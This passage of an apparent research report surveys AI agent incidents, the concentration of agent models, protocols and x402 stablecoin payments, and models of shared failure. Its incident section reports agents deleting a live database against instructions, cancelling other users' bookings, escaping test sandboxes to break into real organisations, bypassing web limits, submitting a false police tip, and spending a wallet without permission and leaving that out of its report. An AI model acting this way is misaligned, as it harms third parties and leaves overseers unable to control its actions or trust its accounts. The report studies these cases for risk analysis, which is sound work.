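Excess permission usually does harm by making another mistake more serious. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data. The agent ignored his instruction, but it could delete the database only because it had access to live data as well as test data.

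The gym assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list in August 2026 also had more access than its task required. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that Aikido Security built an imitation of the booking system and tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it through OpenClaw. The agent got around the limit on early bookings in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's confirmed booking in two. The imitation did not check who owned a booking before cancelling it. Ten runs on one imitation can't show how often this happens at real gyms, but they make the original story easier to believe.

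### Actions nobody asked for

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of action its models took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but this is hard for outsiders to check because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

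The Philadelphia police have publicly described a false tip they received from an AI model. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when, on 18 July, it reached the department's page on unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general, though a human clerk with the same list would have known not to pose as a witness.

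IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the model left the name and contact fields empty. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, a delay the department called "unacceptable". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

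Security tests did more harm. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models under test had exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, given the task of breaking into fictional companies, broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

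In the most serious incident, a model attacked a real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. The company's web domain matched the fictional target's name. In another incident, a malicious package that Claude published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, the model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

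Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, which the first search missed and the company discovered in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on a similar challenge, with the model's usual safeguards against hacking disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is about one run in five, while Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. In every AISI run, the model had an open connection and a challenge that encouraged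 it to break into systems, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may never have come close to reaching the open internet. Neither rate applies to an agent doing ordinary work, such as booking hotel rooms, with its safeguards on.

### Where money was involved

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent somebody else's tokens without permission. The model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and needed to pay fees on a test network. After failing to get free tokens, it used a funded wallet, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens had little real value. But *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the agent left the spending out of its report, so an owner who relied only on the agent's account would have missed it.

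The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw* (2026) reports three further flaws in x402 payment software, which developers had patched by October. One could have let a dishonest seller take the entire token balance of an agent that signs payments automatically. The others could have let buyers avoid paying or let an attacker misuse a wallet login. A flaw counts as an incident only if someone exploits it, and a victim might never notice the exploitation when payments are only a cent or so.

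### How many cases involved two agents

The table sorts the thirteen cases by main cause, though several had more than one.

| Case | Main cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Leaked credentials | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August |
| Moltbook, January 2026 | Leaked credentials | Moltbook restricted access to its database |
| Asana's MCP server, June 2025 | Bad software supply | Asana repaired the server before restoring it |
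| Postmark imitation, September 2025 | Bad software supply | The developer deleted the package, but installed copies kept working |
| ClawHub skills, February 2026 | Bad software supply | OpenClaw began working with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service |
| Cline, February 2026 | Hostile text | Cline replaced the bad version and cancelled the credential |
| Replit, July 2025 | Excess permission | Replit separated test databases from live ones |
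| Gym booking, August 2026 | Excess permission | The assistant could not restore the other customer's place |
| Claude on real websites, disclosed October 2026 | Agent's own choice | Anthropic cut live web access in internal evaluations |
| OpenAI wallet, June 2026 | Agent's own choice | OpenAI published a report on the case |
| Anthropic's security tests, from January 2026 | Agent's own choice, after a faulty set-up | Anthropic added a filter that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person |
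| UK AI Security Institute test, reported August 2026 | Agent's own choice | The institute stopped enabling internet access as standard |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agent's own choice | OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Anthropic reviewed its own tests |

Moltbook is the only one of the thirteen cases in which agents dealt with one another, and the failure there was an ordinary database mistake. No case involved one company's agent deceiving another company's agent into a purchase or a leak. This fits the finding by Reid and colleagues that companies seldom connected their agents on purpose in mid-2026, since such rare contact can't produce many incidents. Some cases may also go unrecognized. For example, a hotel that cannot tell an agent from its user would record a dispute between two agents as an ordinary customer complaint.

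The number of cases under each cause doesn't reliably show which cause is most common. Five of the thirteen cases fall under the agent's own choice largely because two AI companies examined their own models and published what they found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which describes the new filter, also mentions misconfigured test environments that models had made use of without harming any outside system. Few companies that only use agents have published anything comparable.

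### What the surveys measure

Surveys produce much larger numbers. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for its *State of AI Agent Security 2026* and reported that 88% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected security or privacy incident involving agents in the past year. In a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals by SailPoint, an identity software company, 80% said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions. These included reaching systems they were not supposed to use (39%) and revealing credentials (23%).

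Both companies sell products meant to prevent such incidents, and people who answer a survey about agent security are probably more interested in the subject than most, a bias that more respondents would not correct. The definitions are also loose. A "suspected" incident may turn out to be nothing, and an "unintended action" could be anything from opening the wrong file to deleting a database.

The percentage of organisations that had an incident is also a poor guide to how often an individual agent goes wrong, because the chance of at least one incident rises with the number of agents, just as it does with repeated attacks. If agents fail independently, a company with 100 agents that each have about a 2% chance of an incident in a year has about an 88% chance of at least one. So does a company with ten agents that each have about a 19% chance. Gravitee's figure is therefore compatible with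 very different levels of risk per agent, even if every respondent answered accurately.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* asked a narrower question and found a much lower rate. Of the 600 organisations it studied, all of which had suffered a data breach, 13% reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and another 8% did not know. That sample is also unrepresentative, and an AI application is not necessarily an agent. Much of the gap is probably because IBM asked about breaches, while Gravitee asked about suspicions.

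Teleport, which sells access controls, surveyed 205 security and infrastructure leaders in 2026, and 70% said that AI systems at their organisation had more access than a person would get for the same job. Among organisations that considered their AI over-privileged, 76% reported incidents, compared with 17% of those that gave it only the access it needed. The direction of this difference is consistent with what happened at Replit, where narrower access would have saved the database, but its size is less trustworthy. Companies that use AI more widely may both grant more access and have more occasions for something to go wrong, and a manager who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to decide that the system had too much access.

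### What is known about frequency

The thirteen cases are a minimum, because the public learns only of incidents that somebody detected and then disclosed. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, although it had complete transcripts and its own models to search them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could search on that scale. A hotel or a travel company certainly could not run such a search.

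The surveys suggest that security staff are worried and that many have seen an agent do something wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often agents cause harm. No published figure supports a rate of harm per agent, per task or per purchase in ordinary business use. Comparisons between years are also unreliable because there are now many more agents, users and people looking for faults than in 2025.

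Compulsory reporting would help with part of this. The Next Web notes that the EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. Such duties apply only once a company knows about an incident, which gives companies a reason not to look. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder would probably also fall below a legal threshold of "serious", though the same behaviour on another form could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

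A useful incident report would separate confirmed harm from suspicion and near misses, and say when the incident began, when someone noticed it and when the victims learned of it. It would also record which permissions the agent held, whether hostile text was involved and whether the other party was an agent. Most importantly, companies would have to publish how many tasks their agents carried out, because ten incidents in a thousand bookings call for a different response than ten in a billion. Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades and keeps them confidential, which encourages people to describe mistakes they might otherwise hide.

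Payments are the easiest place to start measuring how often things go wrong. The card industry already measures fraud as a share of spending, and Visa and Mastercard issue separate tokens for purchases by agents. They could therefore publish fraud and dispute rates for agents' purchases alongside the rates for purchases people make themselves.

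## How concentrated are the frameworks, registries and payment networks that agents use?

The Salesloft theft exposed hundreds of organisations because they had all trusted the same supplier with their access tokens. Agents share many other suppliers, from the companies that train their models to the networks that move their money. Stablecoin payments, which leave a public record, are the only area where researchers have measured in detail how far agents depend on a few companies.

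### One standard, one steward or one operator

People often confuse three kinds of concentration: how many standards are in use, how many bodies maintain them, and how many companies run the services. In email, nearly all mail servers use the same standard for sending messages, and one body, the IETF, maintains it. Many companies run the servers, although Google and Microsoft handle a large share of the mail. Mail would still arrive if the IETF closed, but Gmail's users would receive nothing if Google's mail servers stopped.

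MCP and A2A now have the same steward, the Agentic AI Foundation. It is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic gave MCP to the fund in December 2025. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation six months earlier, and A2A has since moved into the fund. The payment protocol x402 has its own foundation, also under the Linux Foundation. That foundation started in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the payments company Block joined in September. Block also co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the same companies have a say in all three protocols.

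A steward decides what goes into the next version of a standard, so a company that dislikes a change has to persuade the other members or lose compatibility with its partners. But the steward doesn't carry anyone's messages, and it couldn't stop the hotel's agent from answering the travel company's. If the Linux Foundation disappeared, companies could keep using the current versions and maintain the code themselves, because the licences allow it.

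Everyone who uses a shared standard also inherits its gaps, and no company can close them alone. In A2A, for example, the hotel cannot see the traveller's limit. Many developers use the official software kits too, so they share code as well as rules. But a common standard makes suppliers easier to replace. A hotel that offers its reservation system through MCP can serve agents built on any company's model, and it can change the company that hosts its server without those agents' owners having to rebuild anything.

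Agents depend most immediately on companies that run a service, because those companies' computers have to be working when an agent needs them. An open standard with a neutral steward does not prevent a few companies from running most of the service. For example, anyone may run an x402 service, but a few companies handle most of the payments.

### Models, clouds and directories

Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring businesses that use agents. The paper takes this figure from another source and argues from it that one provider's defect could cause many insurance claims at once. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject but also a reason to estimate the risk accurately.

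The 80% is a share of deployments, which can range from a small trial to a bank's entire customer service, so it doesn't measure how much of agents' work depends on the three companies. It also doesn't show how the three divide the market. If each had 27%, losing one would be much less serious than losing a company that had 70%. A business that can switch between two providers is also less exposed than one that has built everything around a single model.

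People often put the combined cloud computing share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly 60%. That figure covers the whole market, most of which has nothing to do with agents. The share of agents that run on those three clouds is not established.

Market shares for agent frameworks are also not established. The 40,000 active OpenClaw instances and the 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's kits are counts, not shares. Automated downloads may inflate the MCP figure, and nobody has a reliable count of all agents. Shares for identity providers are not established either. Companies will probably use the provider that already handles their employees' logins, so any existing concentration would carry over to agents, but this is a guess.

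Agent registries look scattered. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a 2026 study from the crypto trading firm Keyrock, counts more than 104,000 registered agents across at least 15 directories and registries. The count does not show whether one directory holds most of them.

The best evidence on registries of services comes from *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined Coinbase's catalogue of services sold through x402. In June 2026 the catalogue had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. Two sellers accounted for 77.5% of these listings, mostly by generating them from templates.

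Those two sellers had earned only about $2,234 between them. The 25,163 listings led to 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those had ever received as much as $10. When the researchers visited the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 still responded with a request for payment. Such counts are also unreliable. In May, x402station, a company that sells checks on x402 services, attributed 86.9% of 49,314 listings to the top two sellers. It then added a correction saying that the raw count could overstate how many services existed, because some sellers' servers responded in the same way to web addresses that weren't in the catalogue.

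A large share of listings is therefore weak evidence that agents depend on a seller. If both sellers shut down, agents would lose services that hardly anyone pays for. The catalogue matters more, because one company runs it and sellers register there so that agents can find them.

### Most stablecoin payments use USDC

Harvey counts 176 million x402 payments worth $73 million. Of these, 98.6% used USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle, and 76% were for less than 30 cents. Coinbase, Tempo and the crypto company Virtuals collaborated on the study. Coinbase created x402 and Tempo co-created the rival MPP, so both had an interest in presenting the market as large and growing.

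*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a later analysis from the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, supports the finding about USDC. It found in September that USDC made up 99.6% of the value of x402 payments on three blockchains. Nearly every merchant in the catalogue asked for USDC.

Facilitators, the companies that check x402 payments and submit them to a blockchain, are concentrated too. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on the Base blockchain. The largest handled 63.5% of payments there between September 2025 and June 2026, and the largest on the Solana blockchain handled 67.7%. Dune, a blockchain data company, named Coinbase's developer platform as the leading facilitator in autumn 2025.

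A casual look at the blockchain would miss this. The facilitators on Base use 129 separate addresses, which look like 129 competitors. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, runs from nearly 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. Treating each address as a separate business gives 292, a very competitive market. But a single company with a 63.5% share adds 63.5², or about 4,030, by itself. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. One clue that a single company was behind several addresses was that nine of them had almost identical shares, between 3.24% and 3.26%. One company spreading its work evenly would produce that pattern, but independent businesses hardly ever would.

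Base carried 136.7 million payments in that period, compared with at most 49.5 million on Solana. However, a crypto news article, *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments*, reports that a third blockchain, Polygon, has passed Base in dollar value once fake activity is excluded. If that is right, agents now depend less on Coinbase's blockchain but no less on Circle, since payments on Polygon also use USDC.

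The table gives the best figure for each layer, meaning each kind of service that an agent needs.

| Layer | Best figure | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three providers supply over 80% of deployments | 2026, Trout and colleagues, from another source |
| Cloud | Share of agents not established; roughly 60% is a common figure for three companies' share of the whole market | No dated source for agents |
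| Agent frameworks | Not established | None |
| Protocols | Shares not established; MCP and A2A have one steward | August 2026, when A2A joined MCP's foundation |
| Service registries | Two sellers hold 77.5% of the Base listings in Coinbase's x402 catalogue | June 2026, Ling and colleagues |
| Agent registries | Over 104,000 agents in at least 15 directories; largest share not established | 2026, Harvey |
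| Identity providers | Not established | None |
| Settlement: currency | USDC has 99.6% of x402 value | September 2026, Hodge |
| Settlement: facilitators | The largest has 63.5% of x402 payments on Base and 67.7% on Solana | June 2026, Ling and colleagues |

Harvey also divides agent payments into six layers and finds that Coinbase and Stripe are each present in five. Coinbase has a blockchain, wallets, its own system for routing payments, the x402 protocol and a role in governance. Stripe has Tempo's blockchain, the wallet company Privy, the routing company Bridge, MPP and its own compliance systems.

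A company can be present in a layer without controlling it. Coinbase is present in governance as a partner in AP2, but so are many other companies. Stripe is present in settlement through Tempo, but MPP had settled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. A company's presence across the five layers matters more when a seller takes everything from it. A seller that uses Coinbase's wallet, facilitator, catalogue and blockchain depends on one supplier for all four services.

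### What a card fee does to a three-cent purchase

Part of a card fee stays the same however small the purchase is. Suppose the traveller's agent buys a weather forecast for Lisbon at three cents. Harvey puts the fixed card fee at about 30 cents and the cost of a stablecoin transfer on a cheap blockchain at $0.0001. As a share of the price, the two fees are:

card: $0.30 ÷ $0.03 = 1,000%

stablecoin: $0.0001 ÷ $0.03 ≈ 0.3%

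The seller would lose 27 cents on every three-cent forecast paid for by card, because the fixed fee is 30 cents, and any percentage fee would add to the loss. It would keep almost all of the three cents if paid in stablecoin. Sellers of such low-priced items therefore had little choice but to use a blockchain with low fees, and 76% of the payments in the Keyrock study were too small to cover the fixed card fee. The share unsuited to cards is probably larger, because a payment of 40 cents would cover the fee but leave the seller only ten cents. A purchase has to be at least $10 for the fixed fee to take no more than 3% of the price.

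A stablecoin payment may cost more than Harvey's figure of $0.0001. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments on Base cost about $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Their estimates range widely, but even the lowest is several times Harvey's figure. A quarter of a cent would be about 9% of the price of the forecast, still far less than a card fee. The buyer and seller don't normally notice this cost because the facilitator pays it.

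Agents can also avoid the fee floor by buying credit in advance, so blockchains are less of a "necessity" for them than Harvey suggests. If the traveller's agent bought $10 of credit from the weather service by card, that would cover 333 forecasts, and the fixed fee would be less than a tenth of a cent per forecast. Software companies have sold credit this way for years. It works less well for an agent that wants one forecast from a seller it will never use again. The floor therefore mainly affects small purchases from strangers, which x402's designers had in mind.

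USDC and Base took most of the market partly for technical reasons. On Base, x402 relies on a kind of signed transfer that is built into USDC and that many other tokens lack. Coinbase also created x402 and runs both Base and the main catalogue, so a developer who accepts the defaults ends up using USDC on Base. Card fees don't explain this concentration, because several other blockchains are also cheap enough. The defaults would be easier to change than the economics of card fees.

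### What the payment counts mean

Hodge counted more x402 payments in September than Harvey had earlier in the year, but found a total value about $20 million lower. Both figures are running totals, which cannot fall, so the studies must be counting different things. Some studies have also tried to exclude payments that weren't real purchases.

| Study | Data up to | Payments | Total value | Value after removing suspect payments |
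|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | – |
| Visa, with Artemis | 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million after removals | – | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Hodge | September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |

The cleaned totals are closer together than the raw ones, and they rise with time as they should. Visa paid for its study and concludes that larger purchases suit cards, so it had no reason to exaggerate x402's use. However, its article wrongly describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, when $15.0 million divided by 109.6 million payments is about 14 cents.

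People made some of the early x402 payments to speculate on a token, not to buy something an agent needed for its work. In October 2025, people could obtain a new token called PING by sending small payments through x402. The weekly number of payments rose by more than 10,000%, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), an account of a June study by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. TFTC favours Bitcoin over stablecoins, but Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* also reports that PING inflated the early count.

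A larger distortion came from wallets that paid themselves or connected wallets. Ling and colleagues traced where each paying wallet got its money and where the seller's receipts went. They called a payment fictitious if a wallet had paid itself, or if all the money stayed inside a closed group of connected wallets. Fictitious payments made up 21.2% of payments on Base and 54% of the value. Another 63.8% of payments were internal, meaning that the payer and seller belonged to the same connected group but some money eventually left it. The remaining 15% went to sellers outside the payer's group.

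In one case, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In another, 337 wallets funded from a common source made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address returned 98% of the money to the source, so the campaign cost less than $7,000. Such payments are worth making because public rankings order services by the number of completed payments and facilitators cover the network fees. When the largest facilitator on Base introduced a charge for each payment in January 2026, volume collapsed, although some of the big campaigns were ending at about the same time.

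Some of the internal payments may have had real customers behind them. A company that manages wallets for thousands of users could fund them all from one account, which on the blockchain would look much like a company paying itself. Ling and colleagues accept this and don't accuse the operators of anything. They argue only that such payments can't count as evidence of independent buyers. Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone from apparently unconnected payers to services in the catalogue. The real total is somewhere between that and $20.3 million, so we can't tell whether the market is trivial or just small.

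Even a real purchase through x402 may come from an ordinary script rather than an agent. Hodge applied two tests for agent activity to the $25.6 million that remained after cleaning. The looser test accepted small payments of varying amounts. The stricter one also required months of activity and either several sellers or an entry in a public registry of agents. About $1.9 million (7.5%) passed the looser test and about $150,000 (0.6%) passed the stricter one. Agents' actual share could be higher than 7.5%, because both tests would miss an agent that buys the same three-cent forecast every morning.

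The newest figures show more activity, but its purpose is unclear. Chainalysis reported in October that x402 payments on Base had passed 138 million and that more than 87% were for less than ten cents. Grigera Naón reports that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment had fallen from 73 days to 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work, but somebody could equally be topping up a group of wallets to inflate a ranking. Ling and colleagues found that, among wallets active for more than a week, 94% of those making fictitious payments lasted beyond four weeks, compared with 59% of those that paid advertised services.

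Measuring the dollar value of payments instead of their number is of limited help. Chainalysis found in June that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value on Base, up from 49% at first, which Crowdfund Insider presents as a move towards practical uses. But more than half the value that Ling and colleagues examined was fictitious, so large payments can mislead too.

### Beside card payments

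All these sums are tiny compared with Visa's card payments, which came to about $13 trillion in the company's 2024 financial year, or around $25 million a minute. The $73 million in the Keyrock study equals about three minutes of those payments. Cryptopolitan (2026) reported that x402 had its busiest week of the year so far in mid-August, with 8.7 million payments worth $367,950, which is less than Visa's cards carry in a second.

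Agents also use those cards. Visa distinguishes small payments between programs from purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, which look much like ordinary online shopping. Purchases through Meta's Muse agent are of the second kind, and Meta says they average more than $200. A $200 purchase moves as much money as about 6,700 three-cent forecasts. USDC's 99.6% is a share of x402 only, so its share of everything agents buy could be very small. To calculate that share, researchers would need the card networks' totals for agents' purchases.

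Circle's position still matters to a business whose agents buy data a few cents at a time, because the business would have few other ways to pay the same sellers. If the traveller pays for her room by card, she relies on her bank and card network for that purchase, and on Circle only for the few euros in her agent's stablecoin wallet. For both purchases, she also relies on whichever company supplies her agent's model.

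## What happens when a component that most agents share fails or is misused?

Thousands of other people's agents rely on the same bank, card network and model provider as the traveller's agent, so a failure at one of these suppliers can affect everyone at once. The harm depends partly on whether the supplier has stopped working, is working incorrectly, or is being misused by someone who controls it.

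### Outages, shared flaws and misuse

If an outage takes down the model provider's servers, the traveller's agent stops responding and she notices at once. She can book the room herself, unless the hotel's website depends on the same servers.

When a shared component has a flaw, it keeps running but gives wrong results. Suppose an update to a popular model makes agents read room prices without the tax. Agents would start booking rooms above their users' price limits, but their operators would see normal response times and no errors, so a backup wouldn't help until somebody noticed the problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls this kind of failure silent degradation. Its example is a credit-scoring model that keeps answering on time but becomes less and less accurate after the lender starts serving a new kind of customer.

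A shared component can be misused even when it is working properly. Its owner can refuse a rival's agents, raise a fee once customers have no alternative, or freeze an account. An intruder who gets the owner's credentials can use the same powers, as the thief who stole Drift's tokens did. Switching suppliers afterwards doesn't retrieve the data the intruder has copied.

### Ten failures or a thousand

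Suppose a travel company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 10 a day, whether or not the agents share a component.

If 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, and they fail independently, about ten fail on an average day, and between 4 and 16 fail on about 96% of days. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. If they all fail only because of one shared component that fails on 1% of days, all 1,000 fail together on those days and none fail on the others.

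Say the company has enough staff to handle 20 failed bookings a day. If bookings failed independently, it would run short of staff on about 0.15% of days, usually by one or two bookings. With the shared component, it would run short on 1% of days, by 980 bookings each time. Each customer faces the same 1% risk in both cases, so neither a test of one agent nor an average failure rate would reveal the difference.

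### A model of shared failure

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt methods that bank supervisors use for loans. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They start with a single agent:

expected harm ≈ probability × severity × reach

**Probability** is the chance that the agent takes at least one harmful action. It rises with the number of steps in a task, as it does with repeated attacks, so a 0.1% risk per step becomes about 4.9% over 50 steps.

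**Severity** is the harm left after people undo what they can. Suppose somebody catches 80% of wrong bookings in time and the hotel reverses half of those. Then 40% of the money comes back, and a wrong €280 booking costs €168 on average.

**Reach** is how much the action can affect, such as the number of accounts or bookings. With these figures, the expected harm is about €8 if the agent can affect one booking and about €820 if it can affect a hundred.

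An attacker who misleads an agent may also hide the evidence and gain access to more accounts. When these three factors rise together, multiplying their separate averages underestimates the expected harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the expected harm was 2.1 times that product. Attacks occurred in only 3% of the simulated episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

They then consider many agents that use the same model. Each agent's harm has two parts, its own errors and a shock that hits every agent at once. As the number of agents grows, their own errors average out but the shock does not. Nagaraj and Lee measure the result by the average harm per agent in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. If a shock of size M has probability p, which must be no more than 5%, and an agent's own errors average μ, this worst-case figure approaches

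M × p ÷ 0.05 + μ

In their illustration, M is 1, p is 3% and μ is 0.15. The shock is present in three of the five worst cases out of every hundred, so the worst-case figure is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an ordinary average of 0.18. Adding more agents doesn't lower the worst-case figure.

A fault can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose each agent is connected to c others on average, and a compromise crosses each connection with probability q. The number that matters is β = c × q, roughly how many further agents each compromised agent infects. When β is below 1, an outbreak dies out after a few agents. When it is above 1, the outbreak can reach a share S of all agents, where

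S = 1 − e^(−βS)

A β of 1.2 gives 31%, 1.6 gives 64% and 2 gives about 80%, so the small difference between 0.9 and 1.2 matters a lot.

Dividing the agents into 16 groups that cannot contact each other limits an outbreak that starts in one place with a β of 2 to about 5% of all agents. An attacker who starts an outbreak in every group can still reach 80%. If all 16 groups use the same model, a bad update also still reaches every group, because it comes from the provider rather than from other agents.

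To reduce that common exposure, the operator has to keep the shock from reaching some agents or remove their ability to take the harmful action. In Nagaraj and Lee's example of irreversible harm, the worst-case figure is about 0.30, and their formula gives about 0.16 if the shock can reach only half the agents. Faster review after the action does not change the figure.

When agents talk to one another, persuasive messages can spread a compromise further than technical links alone. If the technical links give a β of 0.8, the system looks safe because β is below 1, but persuasion that adds 0.4 raises it to 1.2. This assumes that an agent persuaded to act can then spread the compromise by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, β doesn't exceed 1 for either route and the outbreak dies out.

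Agents running on different models can also fail together if they rely more on each other under stress. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this added reliance would create a common risk, but they call it a conjecture that agents behave this way, and no experiment has yet tested it.

The formulas follow from the assumptions, and simulations reproduced them. But the simulations used the same assumptions, so they check the mathematics and not whether real agents behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers for illustration and assumed that any two agents are equally likely to be connected, whereas real agents cluster around marketplaces and popular services. Most networks would still have a threshold, but its value could differ.

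Their strongest conclusion, that only prevention works against irreversible harm, is partly a matter of definition, because they assume that review happens too late to stop the action and count a person's approval beforehand as prevention. The model also takes the shared shock as given. The probability of that shock is the most important number in the model and the hardest to estimate, since an operator may have seen one such event or none.

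### Outages and a flaw that reached AI services

On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) were updating the same address records. AWS ran the copies separately so that the system could survive the loss of one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one copy had fallen behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other services use, without an address in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The automatic system couldn't repair the record, so engineers fixed it by hand.

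AWS restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and became overloaded when it tried to reconnect them all. AWS had no established procedure for dealing with that. Later, faulty health checks took working equipment out of service.

The failure also reached the service that issues temporary credentials, and some customers couldn't sign in. Users of one AWS database product lost access in every region because the product looked up certain users through a service in Virginia. Security specialists recommend short-lived tokens for agents, but an outage like this shows a drawback, because an honest agent can't continue if the issuer is down when its token expires.

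Tech.co's *Amazon Says the Issue Behind Major AWS Outage Is 'Mitigated'* reported that the outage affected over 1,000 websites and services, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, but nobody has published a count of the agents that stopped.

A month later, on 18 November, a failure at Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. The two assistants come from rival companies, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Cloudflare traced the failure to an oversized file in the system that helps websites tell bots from people.

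In May 2026, a cooling failure at an AWS data centre in Virginia disrupted the crypto exchange Coinbase for roughly seven hours. Coinbase warned of delays in sending and receiving cryptocurrency. That same week, AWS had formed a partnership with Coinbase for a new service that lets agents make payments, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By 'Thermal Event'*. The outage shows that a failure at a cloud provider can quickly disrupt a payment company, though it is not evidence that any agent's payment failed.

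CRN also reports that drone strikes hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. Spreading work over several buildings protects a customer when the cooling fails in one of them, but much less when a war damages several at once.

All of these outages were obvious within minutes, but shared flaws at Anthropic took much longer to find. In September 2025 the company reported that three infrastructure bugs had been making some of Claude's answers worse since early August. At the worst point, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. About 30% of users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. The service stayed available throughout, and Anthropic's quality tests did not detect the problems users were complaining about.

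### When a stablecoin loses its peg or its issuer freezes it

Almost all x402 payments use USDC, so its issuer, Circle, is another shared component. On 10 March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, where Circle kept $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion that backed USDC. The coin fell from a dollar to about 87 cents the next day. It recovered once the US government promised to protect all the bank's depositors.

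The price fell by more than the possible loss could explain. Even if Circle had lost the entire $3.3 billion, each coin would still have been backed by about 92 cents. It was a weekend, so the banks were closed and holders couldn't exchange their coins for dollars at the full price.

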